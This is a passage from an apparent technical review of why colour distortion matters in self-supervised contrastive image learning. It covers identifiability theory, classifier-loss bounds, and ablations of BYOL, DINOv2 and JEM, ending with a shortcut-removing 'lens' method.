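The first part is the average squared distance between the outputs for a picture x and its view x̃, so a low value means close agreement. H is the entropy of the outputs. It is highest when they spread evenly over the available space, here a box where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The contrastive loss approaches a similar combination of agreement and spread as the number of negatives grows without limit.

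Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that a network with the lowest possible value keeps all of the content and none of the style. Its output is h(c), where h is an invertible function that may scramble the content but loses none of it. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- All views of a picture have exactly the same content.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and can move to any nearby value.
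- The factors vary continuously, and every combination of values can occur.
- The process f is smooth and invertible, so a picture determines its factors.
- The output has exactly as many dimensions as the content.
- There is unlimited data, and training finds the best possible network.

The lowest possible value is zero, because distances can't be negative and the entropy in this box is at most zero. A network whose output depends only on content and is spread evenly over the box reaches zero. Any other network that reaches zero must also give both views the same output and fill the box evenly. Its output therefore can't depend on style, because small changes in style would make some pairs disagree. It also can't merge different contents, because a smooth network that did so couldn't fill the box evenly.

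The content and style factors don't have to be independent. In a simulation with five of each, a trained network's output explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. It explained 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. Similarly, one could guess that a lemon is yellow from the output of a network that has discarded colour, because the output still identifies the object as a lemon.

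### Colour as content

If cropping is the only augmentation and crops keep a picture's overall colour, that colour is part of the content, and the theorem implies that the best network must keep it. Adding colour distortion makes hue part of the style, so the best network must discard it.

This explains why colour distortion removes colour from the features, but not why the features get better at recognising objects. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, so class is content with or without colour distortion, and the best network should keep it either way. In the suppression experiments, however, networks often learned an easy shared feature and neglected a harder one.

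Von Kügelgen and colleagues found the same thing when they tested cropping and colour distortion on computer-generated pictures whose factors they knew. Each picture showed one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight and against a coloured background. They trained a ResNet-18 contrastively to output eight numbers for each picture, then tried to predict each factor from them. For comparison, they also made views by re-rendering the scene with some factors changed, which fits the theorem's assumptions much better than altering the pixels.

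| How the views differ | Accuracy on object class | Variation in background hue explained |
|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Rendered again with new positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.00 |

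With small crops alone, the background hue could be predicted perfectly from the network's output, but the object could be identified no better than by guessing (about one in seven). Adding colour distortion to the same crops raised object accuracy to 1.00. The crops must therefore have contained enough information to recognise the objects, but the network failed to learn it when it could match views by hue. The scores are averages over three runs, with very little variation between them. This is some of the most direct evidence for the colour explanation, although a single background hue is a much simpler cue than a photograph's colour histogram.

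The views rendered with new positions also shared their background hue, yet the network learned both the hue and the object, so an easy colour cue does not always suppress object class. Re-rendering the scene keeps the object's identity exactly the same in both views, whereas a crop may cut off most of the object. Perhaps colour suppresses object class mainly when class is the less reliable cue.

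### Where the theorem and practice part

The theorem rules out feature suppression because the penalty for leaving out content is infinite. If the content has eight dimensions and the network encodes only hue, its outputs lie on a curve inside an eight-dimensional box. A curve has no volume, so the entropy of the outputs is minus infinity. SimCLR estimates the spread of the outputs from a limited number of negatives, so the penalty is much smaller, and a network can avoid most of it by encoding colour alone.

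The output must also have the right number of dimensions. In further simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a network with too few dimensions learned a mixture of only some of the content, while one with too many encoded style in the spare dimensions. Nobody knows how many dimensions the content of photographs has, and SimCLR's z always has 128. Spare dimensions might be why z still shows whether a view is grey, which counts as style.

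*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves that a network can reach the best score while ignoring a feature. The number of dimensions also explains why this doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof concerns a single feature with enough dimensions to fill the whole output, whereas in the theorem the output has room for all of the content, so one part of the content can't fill it.

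Perfect optimisation is equally unrealistic, because the gradient may become very small long before the network has encoded all the content. Even if the network did encode all of it, the theorem allows the representation to be any invertible function of the content, so a linear classifier might still fail to recover the object's class.

In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) question the division into content and style. They argue that strong cropping changes every factor, some more than others, because it can reduce a view to a few pixels. If so, neither a photograph's colour histogram nor its object class counts as content under the theorem's strict definition, because a crop can change the histogram or miss the object. They modified the contrastive loss and proved that the new version can recover factors that change by different amounts.

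### A bound on the classifier's loss

Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, take a network f, however well or badly it has trained, and limit how badly a simple classifier can do with its outputs. The classifier compares a picture's output with the average output of each class. Its loss, R_class, satisfies

$$R_{\text{class}}\le\frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big[R_{\text{con}}-\tau\,\mathbb{E}\log(\mathrm{Col}+1)+D_{\text{class}}+D_{\text{picture}}\Big]$$

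| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_con | The contrastive risk, which is the average contrastive loss |
| Col | The number of collisions, meaning negatives that belong to the same class as the view |
| τ | The probability of at least one collision |
| D_class | The distance from a view of one picture to the closest view of another picture in the same class, on average |
| D_picture | The distance between the two most different views of one picture, on average |

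The distances are between the network's outputs, which have length 1. This version assumes that an unaltered picture's output is the average of its views' outputs. Without that assumption, D_picture counts five times.

Under the bound, a network trained on crops can have a low contrastive risk and still have poor features. Suppose the network matches views by colour. Crops of a red car get similar outputs, so D_picture is small, and other pictures get different outputs, so R_con is also low. But no crop of the red car comes close to any crop of a blue car. If their outputs are at right angles, this pair contributes about 1.41 to D_class, and the classifier may have trouble putting both cars in one class. A large bound doesn't prove that the classifier does badly, though, because its actual loss may be far below the bound.

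The bound is also far too loose to predict SimCLR's accuracy. With 8,190 negatives from 1,000 equally common classes, the probability of no collision is 0.999⁸¹⁹⁰, or about 0.0003, so the fraction in front multiplies the bracket by about 3,600. Even with the best possible contrastive risk and both distances at zero, the limit on the classifier's loss is above 17,000, while a classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 6.9.

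This looseness comes from how Cui and colleagues treat collisions, an approach they took from earlier work. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, show that some older bounds of this kind become very large as the number of negatives grows. In their own bound, the term for the negatives shrinks instead, to about 0.03 with 8,190 negatives. Cui and colleagues point out that other collision terms could replace theirs without affecting the two distances, which are the useful part of their result.

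### How cropping and colour distortion change the distances

To analyse particular augmentations, Cui and colleagues replace distances between the network's outputs with distances between pixels. They assume the network never magnifies a pixel difference by more than a fixed factor. They also divide each picture into areas, such as a car's wheels, windscreen and headlights.

A small crop can show just one part of a picture, so a crop of one car's wheel can closely match a crop of another car's wheel. A larger crop more often includes several parts, so it closely matches a crop of another picture only if the parts are arranged similarly in both. Smaller crops therefore reduce D_class, but they also increase D_picture, because one view of a car can show a wheel and the other the windscreen.

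Colour distortion can reduce D_class further by making two wheels equally bright. Cui and colleagues model it as multiplying each colour channel by a random factor, and calculate that it halves their limit on the distance between two crops of the same kind of area. That overstates the effect, because they use a separate factor for every pixel in the calculation, while their definition allows only one per channel. With one factor per channel, and pixel values whose spread is half their average, the limit falls by only about 5%.

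The model assumes that all areas of the same kind have the same average colour, so it leaves out what is probably the larger benefit of colour distortion. Real car doors may be red or blue. Cropping can't make a red door and a blue door alike, but changing the colour channels separately can, and so can greyscale conversion if the doors are equally light. These changes also increase D_picture, because two crops of one red door may then have very different colours.

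Colour distortion does little without cropping because whole pictures also differ in layout. It might give two cars the same colour, but the wheels in one picture would still be where the road is in the other. Cui and colleagues use this to explain why colour distortion scored so poorly without cropping in Chen and colleagues' pairwise experiment.

As either augmentation gets stronger, D_class falls and D_picture rises, so their sum can be lowest at an intermediate strength. The mathematics doesn't determine where the minimum is, and it could be at either end of the range. The contrastive risk also changes with the augmentation, so the smallest sum doesn't necessarily give the lowest bound.

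Cui and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for 1,000 epochs with a batch size of 1,024. They varied the range of crop sizes and the probability of colour jitter separately. By default, crops covered 20% to 100% of the image, and jitter and greyscale had SimCLR's usual probabilities.

Smaller crops and more frequent jitter reduced the distance between pictures of the same class and increased the distance between views of one picture, in the pixels and in the networks' outputs. Both distances shrank during training, but the differences between settings persisted to the end. The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances gave the highest linear accuracy on both datasets.

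These results support the trade-off, but they give little evidence about training on crops alone. Cui and colleagues varied how often they applied jitter, but not its strength. They also kept greyscale conversion at its default while varying the jitter, so the networks always had some protection against matching by hue.

### Links between pictures of the same class

The two distances matter for recognising objects mainly because augmentation can make different pictures look alike. Agreement training directly rewards only matches between views of the same picture, but it can still group two cars if each can produce nearly the same view, such as a close-up of a tyre. Training pulls each car's other views towards the tyre view, so the two cars end up close together.

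*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) represents possible views as points in a graph, with a link between two views if the same picture can produce both. Two very different French bulldogs may share no similar views, but a chain of other French bulldogs can connect them. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, for a variant of the contrastive loss, a linear classifier makes few errors if there are few links between classes and the network's output has more dimensions than the graph has separate clusters.

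This gives another reason why colour distortion could help. If each of 1,000 classes split into ten clusters by colour, there would be 10,000 clusters, far more than the 2,048 dimensions of h. Colour distortion would merge the clusters within each class, for example by linking red cars to blue ones, and so reduce the number of dimensions needed. But even 1,000 clusters would exceed the 128 dimensions of z, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that SimCLR will succeed.

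*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) assumes that chains of shared views connect all the pictures in a class. In later work, Zhang and colleagues use this assumption to bound how far apart those pictures' outputs can be. If any two views of one picture have outputs at most ε apart, two pictures joined by a chain of D links have outputs at most (D + 1)ε apart.

Without such links, a network can place each picture at a random point, as long as all views of that picture go to the same point. Zhang and colleagues proved that the contrastive loss can then reach its minimum while the classifier does little better than guessing. In their experiments with different augmentations on CIFAR-10, the loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while linear accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

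Zhang and colleagues also varied the crop size on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 25% when crops covered at least 99% of the picture, 75% when they covered 8% to 100%, and 29% when they covered only 1% to 3%. At the most accurate setting, 96.4% of links joined pictures of the same class, while with the smallest crops 87.6% joined pictures of different classes. They estimated the links from distances in a trained network's features, so the link percentages partly reflect what that network had learned.

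Colour distortion can create harmful links as well as useful ones. The hue change that makes a red car resemble a blue one can also make a lemon resemble a lime. Cui and colleagues object that two real photographs almost never produce exactly the same view, so their bound uses distances, which can be small even when no views are identical.

### Which shared feature comes first?

None of these theories predicts that a network trained on crops will learn colour before shape. The content and style theorem describes only the best possible network, which has learned both. Cui and colleagues' bound applies to any network, but it takes the distances between outputs as given. It can therefore reflect that a trained network separates red cars from blue ones, but it cannot predict this before training. The graph theories show which pictures augmentation can bring together, but not the order in which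 the network learns the features that bring them together.

Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, show that many solutions can be equally good. They studied simplified versions of cropping, brightness and contrast changes, and blur. Their crops only shift the picture, keeping its full size and wrapping it around at the edges. With these augmentations, a network can reach the lowest possible loss by measuring how strongly a picture varies at a few spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine texture. The network needs no information about objects, and the result holds even for pictures of random noise.

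Torralba and Weiss's proof uses a loss that matches the contrastive loss only when the outputs follow a normal distribution, but they found that the two losses gave nearly the same results in practice. Networks with a single layer of filters learned wave-like patterns, as the theory predicts. When they were trained on colour photographs, each pattern responded to light and dark, to red against green, or to blue against yellow. When the training used a realistic combination of flips, variable crops and colour jitter, the filters instead responded to small local details.

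Many sets of frequencies give the same lowest loss, so the loss can't determine which set a network will learn. Torralba and Weiss found that the path of gradient descent affects which set it learns. Predicting that colour comes first would therefore require a theory of how the network trains, including its starting weights and how quickly it can learn each feature.

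## Do other methods and larger datasets still need colour distortion?

In theory, the order in which a network learns features depends on the training process, so a different method might learn about objects even when its views share the same colours. Some methods lose less performance than SimCLR when trained without colour distortion, and one loses very little when trained on enough images. Others still depend heavily on colour distortion, including a method published in October 2026.

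### BYOL without colour distortion

BYOL trains without negatives. It keeps two copies of the network, called the *online* and the *target* network. The online network receives one view of a picture and, through a small extra network called the predictor, predicts the target network's output for the other view. Training adjusts only the online network. After each step, the target's weights ξ move a little way towards the online network's weights θ:

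$$\xi\leftarrow\tau\xi+(1-\tau)\theta$$

Here τ is a decay rate, not a temperature. At 0.99, the starting value in the runs below, the target's old weights lose half their influence in about 69 steps. The loss for a pair is the squared distance between the prediction q and the target's output z′, after scaling both to length 1:

$$\ell=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(q,z')$$

This loss does not prevent both networks from giving every picture the same output. Grill and colleagues did not see this collapse in the complete method, but accuracy fell below 1% when they removed either the predictor or the slowly updated target.

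They ran the same augmentation test on BYOL as on SimCLR.

| Augmentations | BYOL, linear evaluation |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.5% |
| Full recipe without blur | 71.2% |
| Full recipe without jitter | 71.8% |
| Full recipe without greyscale | 70.3% |
| Full recipe without jitter or greyscale | 63.4% |
| Crop and colour distortion only | 70.7% |
| Crop and blur only | 61.1% |
| Crop only | 59.4% |

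Training on crops alone lowers BYOL's accuracy by 13.1 points, a relative drop of 18%, and SimCLR's by 27.6 points, a relative drop of 41%. Colour distortion is still by far the most useful addition to cropping. It raises BYOL's accuracy by 11.3 points, while blur raises it by 1.7.

Jitter and greyscale can replace each other in BYOL, as they could in SimCLR. Removing jitter lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and removing greyscale lowers it by 2.2, but removing both lowers it by 9.1. BYOL therefore seems to have the same weakness as SimCLR, but to a lesser degree.

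### Why might BYOL depend less on colour?

Grill and colleagues accept the histogram explanation for SimCLR, but argue that colour alone isn't enough to solve BYOL's task. BYOL trains its online network to predict the target network's entire output, so if the target represents anything besides colour, learning to predict that still lowers the loss.

The formula partly supports this. BYOL's loss falls by 2 for each unit of similarity, regardless of how other pictures score. In SimCLR, the corresponding rate shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the partner's similarity rises above that of the other pictures. BYOL's training signal weakens only when the prediction gets close to its target.

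Whether predicting colour is enough for BYOL therefore depends on what its target represents. In the earlier example of the fox and the boat, each output was a three-bin colour histogram. If BYOL's target produced the same histogram, predicting colour would be enough for BYOL too. The target is a delayed copy of the online network, so a feature that the online network drops will soon disappear from the target. The argument better explains why BYOL might keep features the target already has than how it acquires new ones.

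However, a network can learn useful features even by predicting the output of an untrained one. A linear classifier scored 1.4% on the features of a network with random weights, but 18.8% on those of a second network trained to predict the first one's output. Grill and colleagues give this result as the main motivation for BYOL. Because the training included colour distortion, the result doesn't show how BYOL would behave when colour is the easiest part of the target to predict.

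BYOL's protection also seems limited, at least against a signal that no augmentation disturbs. In Chen, Luo and Li's preliminary run on RandBit, BYOL's performance appeared to drop, as that of contrastive methods did.

Grill and colleagues suspect that one of the main reasons for BYOL's robustness is that it uses no negatives. But unlike SimCLR, BYOL also has a slowly updated copy of the network. MoCo v2, which uses both negatives and a slowly updated copy, and SimSiam, which uses neither, help to separate these differences. The table compares how far each method's score falls without colour distortion, using Zhao and colleagues' scores for MoCo v2 and Zini and colleagues' for SimSiam.

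| Method and dataset | Negatives? | Slowly updated copy? | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet | Yes | No | 27.7 |
| MoCo v2, ImageNet | Yes | Yes | 14.5 |
| BYOL, ImageNet | No | Yes | 12.4 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-100 | No | No | 18.0 |

The ImageNet figures compare the full recipe with crops and flips alone, while the SimSiam figure comes from removing jitter and greyscale. MoCo v2 loses only slightly more than BYOL even though it uses negatives, which suggests that the slowly updated copy of the network may do more to limit the drop than the lack of negatives does. This is tentative, because the experiments differ in crop size, training length and other settings, and SimSiam, which has no such copy, lost just 6 points on Tiny ImageNet.

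Grill and colleagues added negatives back to BYOL and, with a suitable temperature, it scored 72.7%, about the same as without them. A cleaner test would be to train this variant on crops alone and see whether negatives bring back the dependence on colour distortion.

Removing colour jitter can hurt BYOL more than it did on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 0.7 points. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues (2022) trained BYOL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and removing jitter lowered linear accuracy by 3.4 points, from 89.3% to 85.9%. The loss was only 0.6 points, from 91.9% to 91.3%, when the network also had to predict how far a view had been rotated.

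This fits the earlier results for clustering methods, where a rotation task also reduced the harm from colour. Addepalli and colleagues give a different reason why the rotation task helps in general. Two crops of one picture sometimes show unrelated things, which makes the matching task noisy, while the correct rotation is always known.

### Removing colour distortion from DINOv2

*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive test of whether larger datasets remove the need for colour distortion. The test used DINOv2 models trained on ImageNet-1k (the usual ImageNet, with 1.28 million pictures), ImageNet-22k (about 14 million) and LVD-142M (142 million).

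DINOv2 doesn't use negatives either. A student network learns from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. Each network converts its output for a view into probabilities over a large set of learned groups, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for a different view of the same picture. Each picture gives two large views and eight small ones. A masked-patch loss also trains the student to predict the teacher's output for parts of a large view that are hidden from the student. Most of the experiments used ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, which divides a picture into small square patches and processes them together.

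Moutakanni and colleagues compared four ways of making the views. *Photometric* changes, such as jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation, alter pixel values without moving anything.

| Setting | Cropping | Photometric changes | Do the views share colours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random size and position | Drawn separately for each view | Unreliably |
| Shared | Random size and position | Drawn once per picture and applied to all its views | Yes |
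| Crop + Resize | Random size and position | None | Yes |
| Crop | Random position at a fixed zoom | None | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means that only cropping can make the colours differ. The next table gives linear evaluation results after training on LVD-142M, with and without the masked-patch loss. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species.

| Setting | ImageNet, full method | ImageNet, no masked-patch loss | iNaturalist, full method | iNaturalist, no masked-patch loss |
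|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

Removing every photometric change and the random resizing lowers the full DINOv2 method's accuracy on ImageNet by one point. The drop is still only 1.9 points without the masked-patch loss, when DINOv2 learns purely by matching views, so that loss doesn't fully explain why the drop is small. The loss could help because it requires the network to infer what is in a hidden patch, which the picture's overall colours don't determine. On iNaturalist the drop is larger, at 2.2 points with the masked-patch loss and 4.9 without.

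Removing the photometric changes lowered scores more when there was less training data. On ImageNet-1k, the Original and Shared networks both scored above 80%, with Original 1.3 points ahead, while Crop + Resize, which omits those changes, scored 78.7%. That is a drop of more than 2.5 points from Original, compared with 0.9 on LVD-142M. Longer training helped the undistorted networks on the two larger collections but harmed them on ImageNet-1k, which Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

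Increasing the size of the network widens the gap between Original and the better of the two undistorted settings, whereas increasing the data narrows it. The gap was 0.6 points for the two smallest networks, 1.1 for ViT-L and 1.5 for a larger one.

The effect of leaving out colour distortion also depends on the later task. Moutakanni and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet-22k and tested them on kinds of pictures that dataset didn't contain. On most of the medical and aerial collections, the networks trained without photometric changes did slightly better. For example, accuracy at judging fire risk from aerial pictures rose from 59.0% with Original to 60.9% with Crop.

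Traffic signs gave a stranger result, with 80.3% for Original, 76.3% for Crop + Resize and 85.1% for Crop. Neither of the last two settings changes colours, so the 8.8-point difference between them must come from resizing or from chance.

### More varied pictures, or less reliable colours?

Moutakanni and colleagues designed Shared to keep the variety that colour distortion adds without rewarding the network for ignoring colour differences between views. A red car might appear green in one pass through the data and blue in the next, but all its views within a pass have the same colour.

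They conclude that colour distortion helps mainly by acting as extra training data. Shared scored at most 1.3 points below Original, and the gap shrank as the real data grew, to 1.0 on ImageNet-22k and 0.4 on LVD-142M. On ImageNet-1k, removing the distortions did more harm than making them the same for every view. This fits the idea that variety matters most when real pictures are scarce.

The runs without the masked-patch loss fit this conclusion less well, because the extra variety didn't consistently help more than separate distortion. On ImageNet, Shared and Crop + Resize both scored 82.6%, so variety added nothing, while separate distortion added 1.4 points. On iNaturalist, variety added 2.8 points and separate distortion added 0.6. Each setting has only one score, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

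Shared doesn't separate the two effects perfectly either. To measure how little the distortions changed the features, Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 distorted versions of each of 100 pictures and compared their features by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared and 0.58 for Crop + Resize. Shared produced about half of the invariance that Original gained over Crop + Resize, without directly rewarding it. Perhaps a network trained on cars in every colour learns to rely less on colour.

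The results from supervised training are hard to reconcile with the extra-data account of SimCLR. Supervised networks see just as much added variety but gain almost nothing from it on ImageNet, so anyone defending the account would have to explain why contrastive networks need variety so much more.

The shrinking gap also doesn't clearly favour the extra-data explanation over the shortcut explanation. If Marty and colleagues' compression argument is right, a network might learn more than a simple colour rule as its dataset grows. Moutakanni and colleagues also found that augmentations help most in short training runs. They suggest that augmentations make the network easier to train, but don't know how. Feature suppression is one possible mechanism. If an easy colour cue only slows the learning of other features, removing the cue should help most when training is short.

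### The same experiment with the wrong settings

DINOv2 comes with two sets of training settings, one tuned for short runs on ImageNet-1k and the other for long runs on larger datasets. Moutakanni and colleagues used each set for its intended purpose in their main comparison. They also tried the long-run settings on ImageNet-1k, and report that switching from Original to Crop + Resize then lowered the score by 29.1 points. That is close to SimCLR's drop in Grill and colleagues' test, and anyone who had tried only those settings on ImageNet-1k would have concluded that DINOv2 needed colour distortion.

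The 29.1-point figure may not measure the effect of removing the distortion. Two of Moutakanni and colleagues' networks, both trained without photometric changes, differ by exactly the same amount, scoring 49.6% with the large-run settings and 78.7% with the small-run ones. Unless the Original network also happened to score 78.7% with the large-run settings, the figure measures the effect of the settings. In either case, undistorted training failed badly with one set of settings and worked reasonably well with the other.

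Most of the difference came from the learning rate. Moutakanni and colleagues started with the large-run settings and switched one at a time to its small-run value. Changing the learning rate raised accuracy from 49.6% to 74.2%. The next most helpful change, to weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small), raised it only to 53.4%.

Poor tuning may also explain some of SimCLR's 27.6-point drop. Grill and colleagues kept the same learning rate throughout their augmentation test, so the networks trained on crops alone used a value suited to the full set of augmentations. It is hard to guess how much this mattered, because SimCLR differs greatly from DINOv2 and a learning rate that is wrong for one may be fine for the other. A few crop-only runs of SimCLR at different learning rates and temperatures would give a much better estimate.

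### Can a network have the colour cue and still learn well?

Shared leaves the colour histogram available for matching and probably makes it more useful. Suppose two photographs both show mostly green forest and have similar histograms. If Shared turns every view of one blue and every view of the other yellow, colour separates them easily. DINOv2 has no negatives to tell apart, but it spreads pictures over many groups and could use these artificial colours to do so.

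The Crop setting preserves colour even more directly. It resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts large views of 224 by 224 from it. Two such views are at most 32 pixels apart in each direction, so they always share at least 73% of their area. Their colour histograms and rough layout of light and dark must therefore be nearly the same. The small views differ more, since each covers only about 15% of the picture.

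DINOv2 nevertheless learned good features in both settings, so not every agreement objective needs colour distortion to do so. The result also shows that a network can learn other features even when the views' colours are easy to match. In a smaller example, a network trained on von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes learned both the background hue and the object.

Chen and colleagues' conjecture was narrower, concerning a contrastive network trained on crops of ImageNet. Moutakanni and colleagues didn't rerun SimCLR or measure how much their networks relied on colour histograms. The DINOv2 networks trained without colour distortion may have ignored the histogram, used it alongside other features, or relied on it only early in training. A high score in linear evaluation is compatible with all three.

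Several differences could explain why DINOv2 copes better without colour distortion than SimCLR does. Its slowly updated teacher may help, as BYOL's target may. Its small views make colour a less reliable shortcut. It also trains a different kind of network, and its most successful runs use much more data. Crop still reached 82.1% on ImageNet without the masked-patch loss, so that loss can't be the whole explanation.

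Cropping remains much harder to replace than colour distortion. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained DINO, which DINOv2 builds on, for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k without the masked-patch loss. It scored 72.6% in linear evaluation with two different large crops of each picture and the usual colour distortion, but 38.5% when all the views were the same crop with different photometric changes.

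This agrees with the low score for colour distortion alone in Chen and colleagues' pairwise experiment. Sunagad and colleagues also tested whether the network's features could match parts of different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs. The matching score fell from 31.2 to 20.1 without different crops. They didn't test the crops without the photometric changes, because they considered those changes necessary at this scale.

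### A newer method that still needs photometric changes

More data doesn't make every method robust. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) introduced JEM in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*. JEM also has a student and a slowly updated teacher, but it matches two views patch by patch. They trained a ViT-L on ImageNet-22k with jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation all switched off. They tested the features on ImageNet with a classifier that can weight some patches more than others, and on ADE20k with a linear classifier that labels every pixel. The ADE20k score measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the correct ones.

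| JEM's training views | ImageNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 82.8% | 48.1 |
| Without small crops | 81.2% | 46.2 |
| Without hidden patches | 82.3% | 45.3 |
| Without a shift between the large student and teacher views | 82.8% | 46.6 |
| Without photometric changes | 74.8% | 31.4 |

Removing the photometric changes lowered scores far more than any other change to the views, by 8 points on ImageNet and about a third on ADE20k. Seitzer and colleagues believe the photometric changes make the features insensitive to pixel-level details, so the network learns what the patches show instead of a shortcut.

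The shortcut they have in mind is more local than a colour histogram. JEM aligns its crops to the same grid, so without photometric changes a patch that appears in both views contains exactly the same pixels, and the network could match it by its own colour and texture. JEM hides 65% of the patches in most of its large student views, which prevents direct copying, but the network may still predict a hidden patch's colour from its neighbours, since a patch surrounded by grass, for example, is probably green.

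Moutakanni and colleagues trained a DINOv2 network of the same size on the same collection with the Crop setting, and it reached 84.0% on ImageNet. The amount of data therefore can't explain why JEM did so much worse without photometric changes. One likely reason is the loss, since DINOv2 compares whole views as well as hidden patches.

Training length may also contribute. The DINOv2 networks trained for 625,000 steps and JEM for 250,000, and photometric distortions seem to matter more in shorter runs. The settings could matter too, because Seitzer and colleagues turned off the distortions without retuning the rest of the recipe, and the learning-rate result for DINOv2 shows how much difference retuning can make. They also removed all four distortions at once, so their test doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from colour.

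JEM also weakens the idea that a slowly updated copy keeps a network from relying on easy cues. JEM has such a copy and uses no negatives, yet it depended on photometric changes much more than DINOv2 did. In the full recipe, removing the slow updating changed JEM's ImageNet accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.0%, after some retuning.

### What current recipes do

Recipes for ordinary photographs have mostly kept colour distortion. According to *Growing to See* (2026), DINOv3's public recipe for ImageNet includes jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation. Seitzer and colleagues built on the DINOv3 code and kept all four in networks of up to seven billion parameters, trained on about 140 million pictures. They tested removing these changes only on the smaller ViT-L, so it is unknown whether their largest network needs them.

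Some methods use much weaker colour distortion. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) trains a DINO-based encoder with brightness shifts of up to 0.1 and hue rotations of up to 0.03 of a turn, both close to one eighth of SimCLR's full strength. The stated aim is to make the features robust to changes in lighting and colour, which is more modest than blocking a shortcut.

For specialised pictures, practice depends on what the colours mean:

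- **Street views.** *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies DINO's ImageNet augmentations, including colour jitter, to photographs taken along streets.
- **Cells.** *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) varies brightness and contrast, and adds occasional blur and solarisation, but lists no changes of hue or saturation.
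- **Multispectral pictures**, which record bands of light beyond red, green and blue. *Self-supervised training for high-resolution close-range multispectral remote sensing imagery* (2026) trains the contrastive method MoCo v3 without jitter, greyscale or solarisation, and calls leaving out jitter common practice in the field.

MoCo v3 is contrastive, so in the multispectral case it could in principle match crops by their colours, much as SimCLR could. Leaving out jitter makes sense where the exact balance between bands carries information, such as about plant health. But without a comparison run with jitter, it is hard to know whether the network learned good features despite the colour cue or whether the cue was useful for the task.

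These choices are weak evidence about what the methods need, because researchers often adopt an existing recipe whole, as the street-view project did with DINO's, and testing the effect of removing one part takes another training run. Colour distortion takes little compute, and even at DINOv2's scale it improved ImageNet accuracy by about a point, so it is worth keeping whether it works by blocking a shortcut or by making the pictures more varied.

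## What else blocks the shortcut, and what does the network use next?

Colour distortion works because someone guessed which cue the network was using and knew how to disrupt it. Researchers have also looked for remedies that need less guesswork. Some train a second network to hide whatever makes the matching task easy, while others change the loss instead of the images.

### A lens that hides the easy cue

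Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, placed a small network called a *lens* between the picture and the encoder. The lens receives a picture and produces a slightly altered one. The encoder learns its training task on the altered pictures, while the lens learns to make the encoder fail. In the simplest version, the lens minimises

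$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\|x_i-L(x_i)\|^2$$

where L_task is the encoder's loss and L(x) is the altered version of picture x. The second term charges the lens for every pixel it changes, since otherwise it could simply paint every picture black. The constant λ sets the price. The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the ones an opponent can spoil most cheaply.

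Minderer and colleagues tested this assumption by adding shortcuts. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to predict how far a picture had been rotated, and revealed the answer with either a small arrow in the corner or a slight shift between the colour channels. Object-recognition accuracy fell from 81.8% on clean pictures to 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift. With the lens, it recovered to 76.8% and 73.5% respectively.

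The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. On four older label-free tasks, the lens raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points. A standard form of adversarial training, which nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, raised it by 1.0 to 2.1 points, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on the lens.

Comparing pictures before and after the lens shows which cues it disrupts. One of the four tasks, Exemplar, is a forerunner of SimCLR in which the network matches altered copies of a picture and separates them from other pictures. In this task the lens tinted whole pictures, which suggests that the network had been matching copies by their average or dominant colour. With the lens, Exemplar performed better without its usual greyscale conversion than with it. This is fairly direct evidence that a trained network can match by colour, although an overall tint is a cruder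 cue than a histogram.

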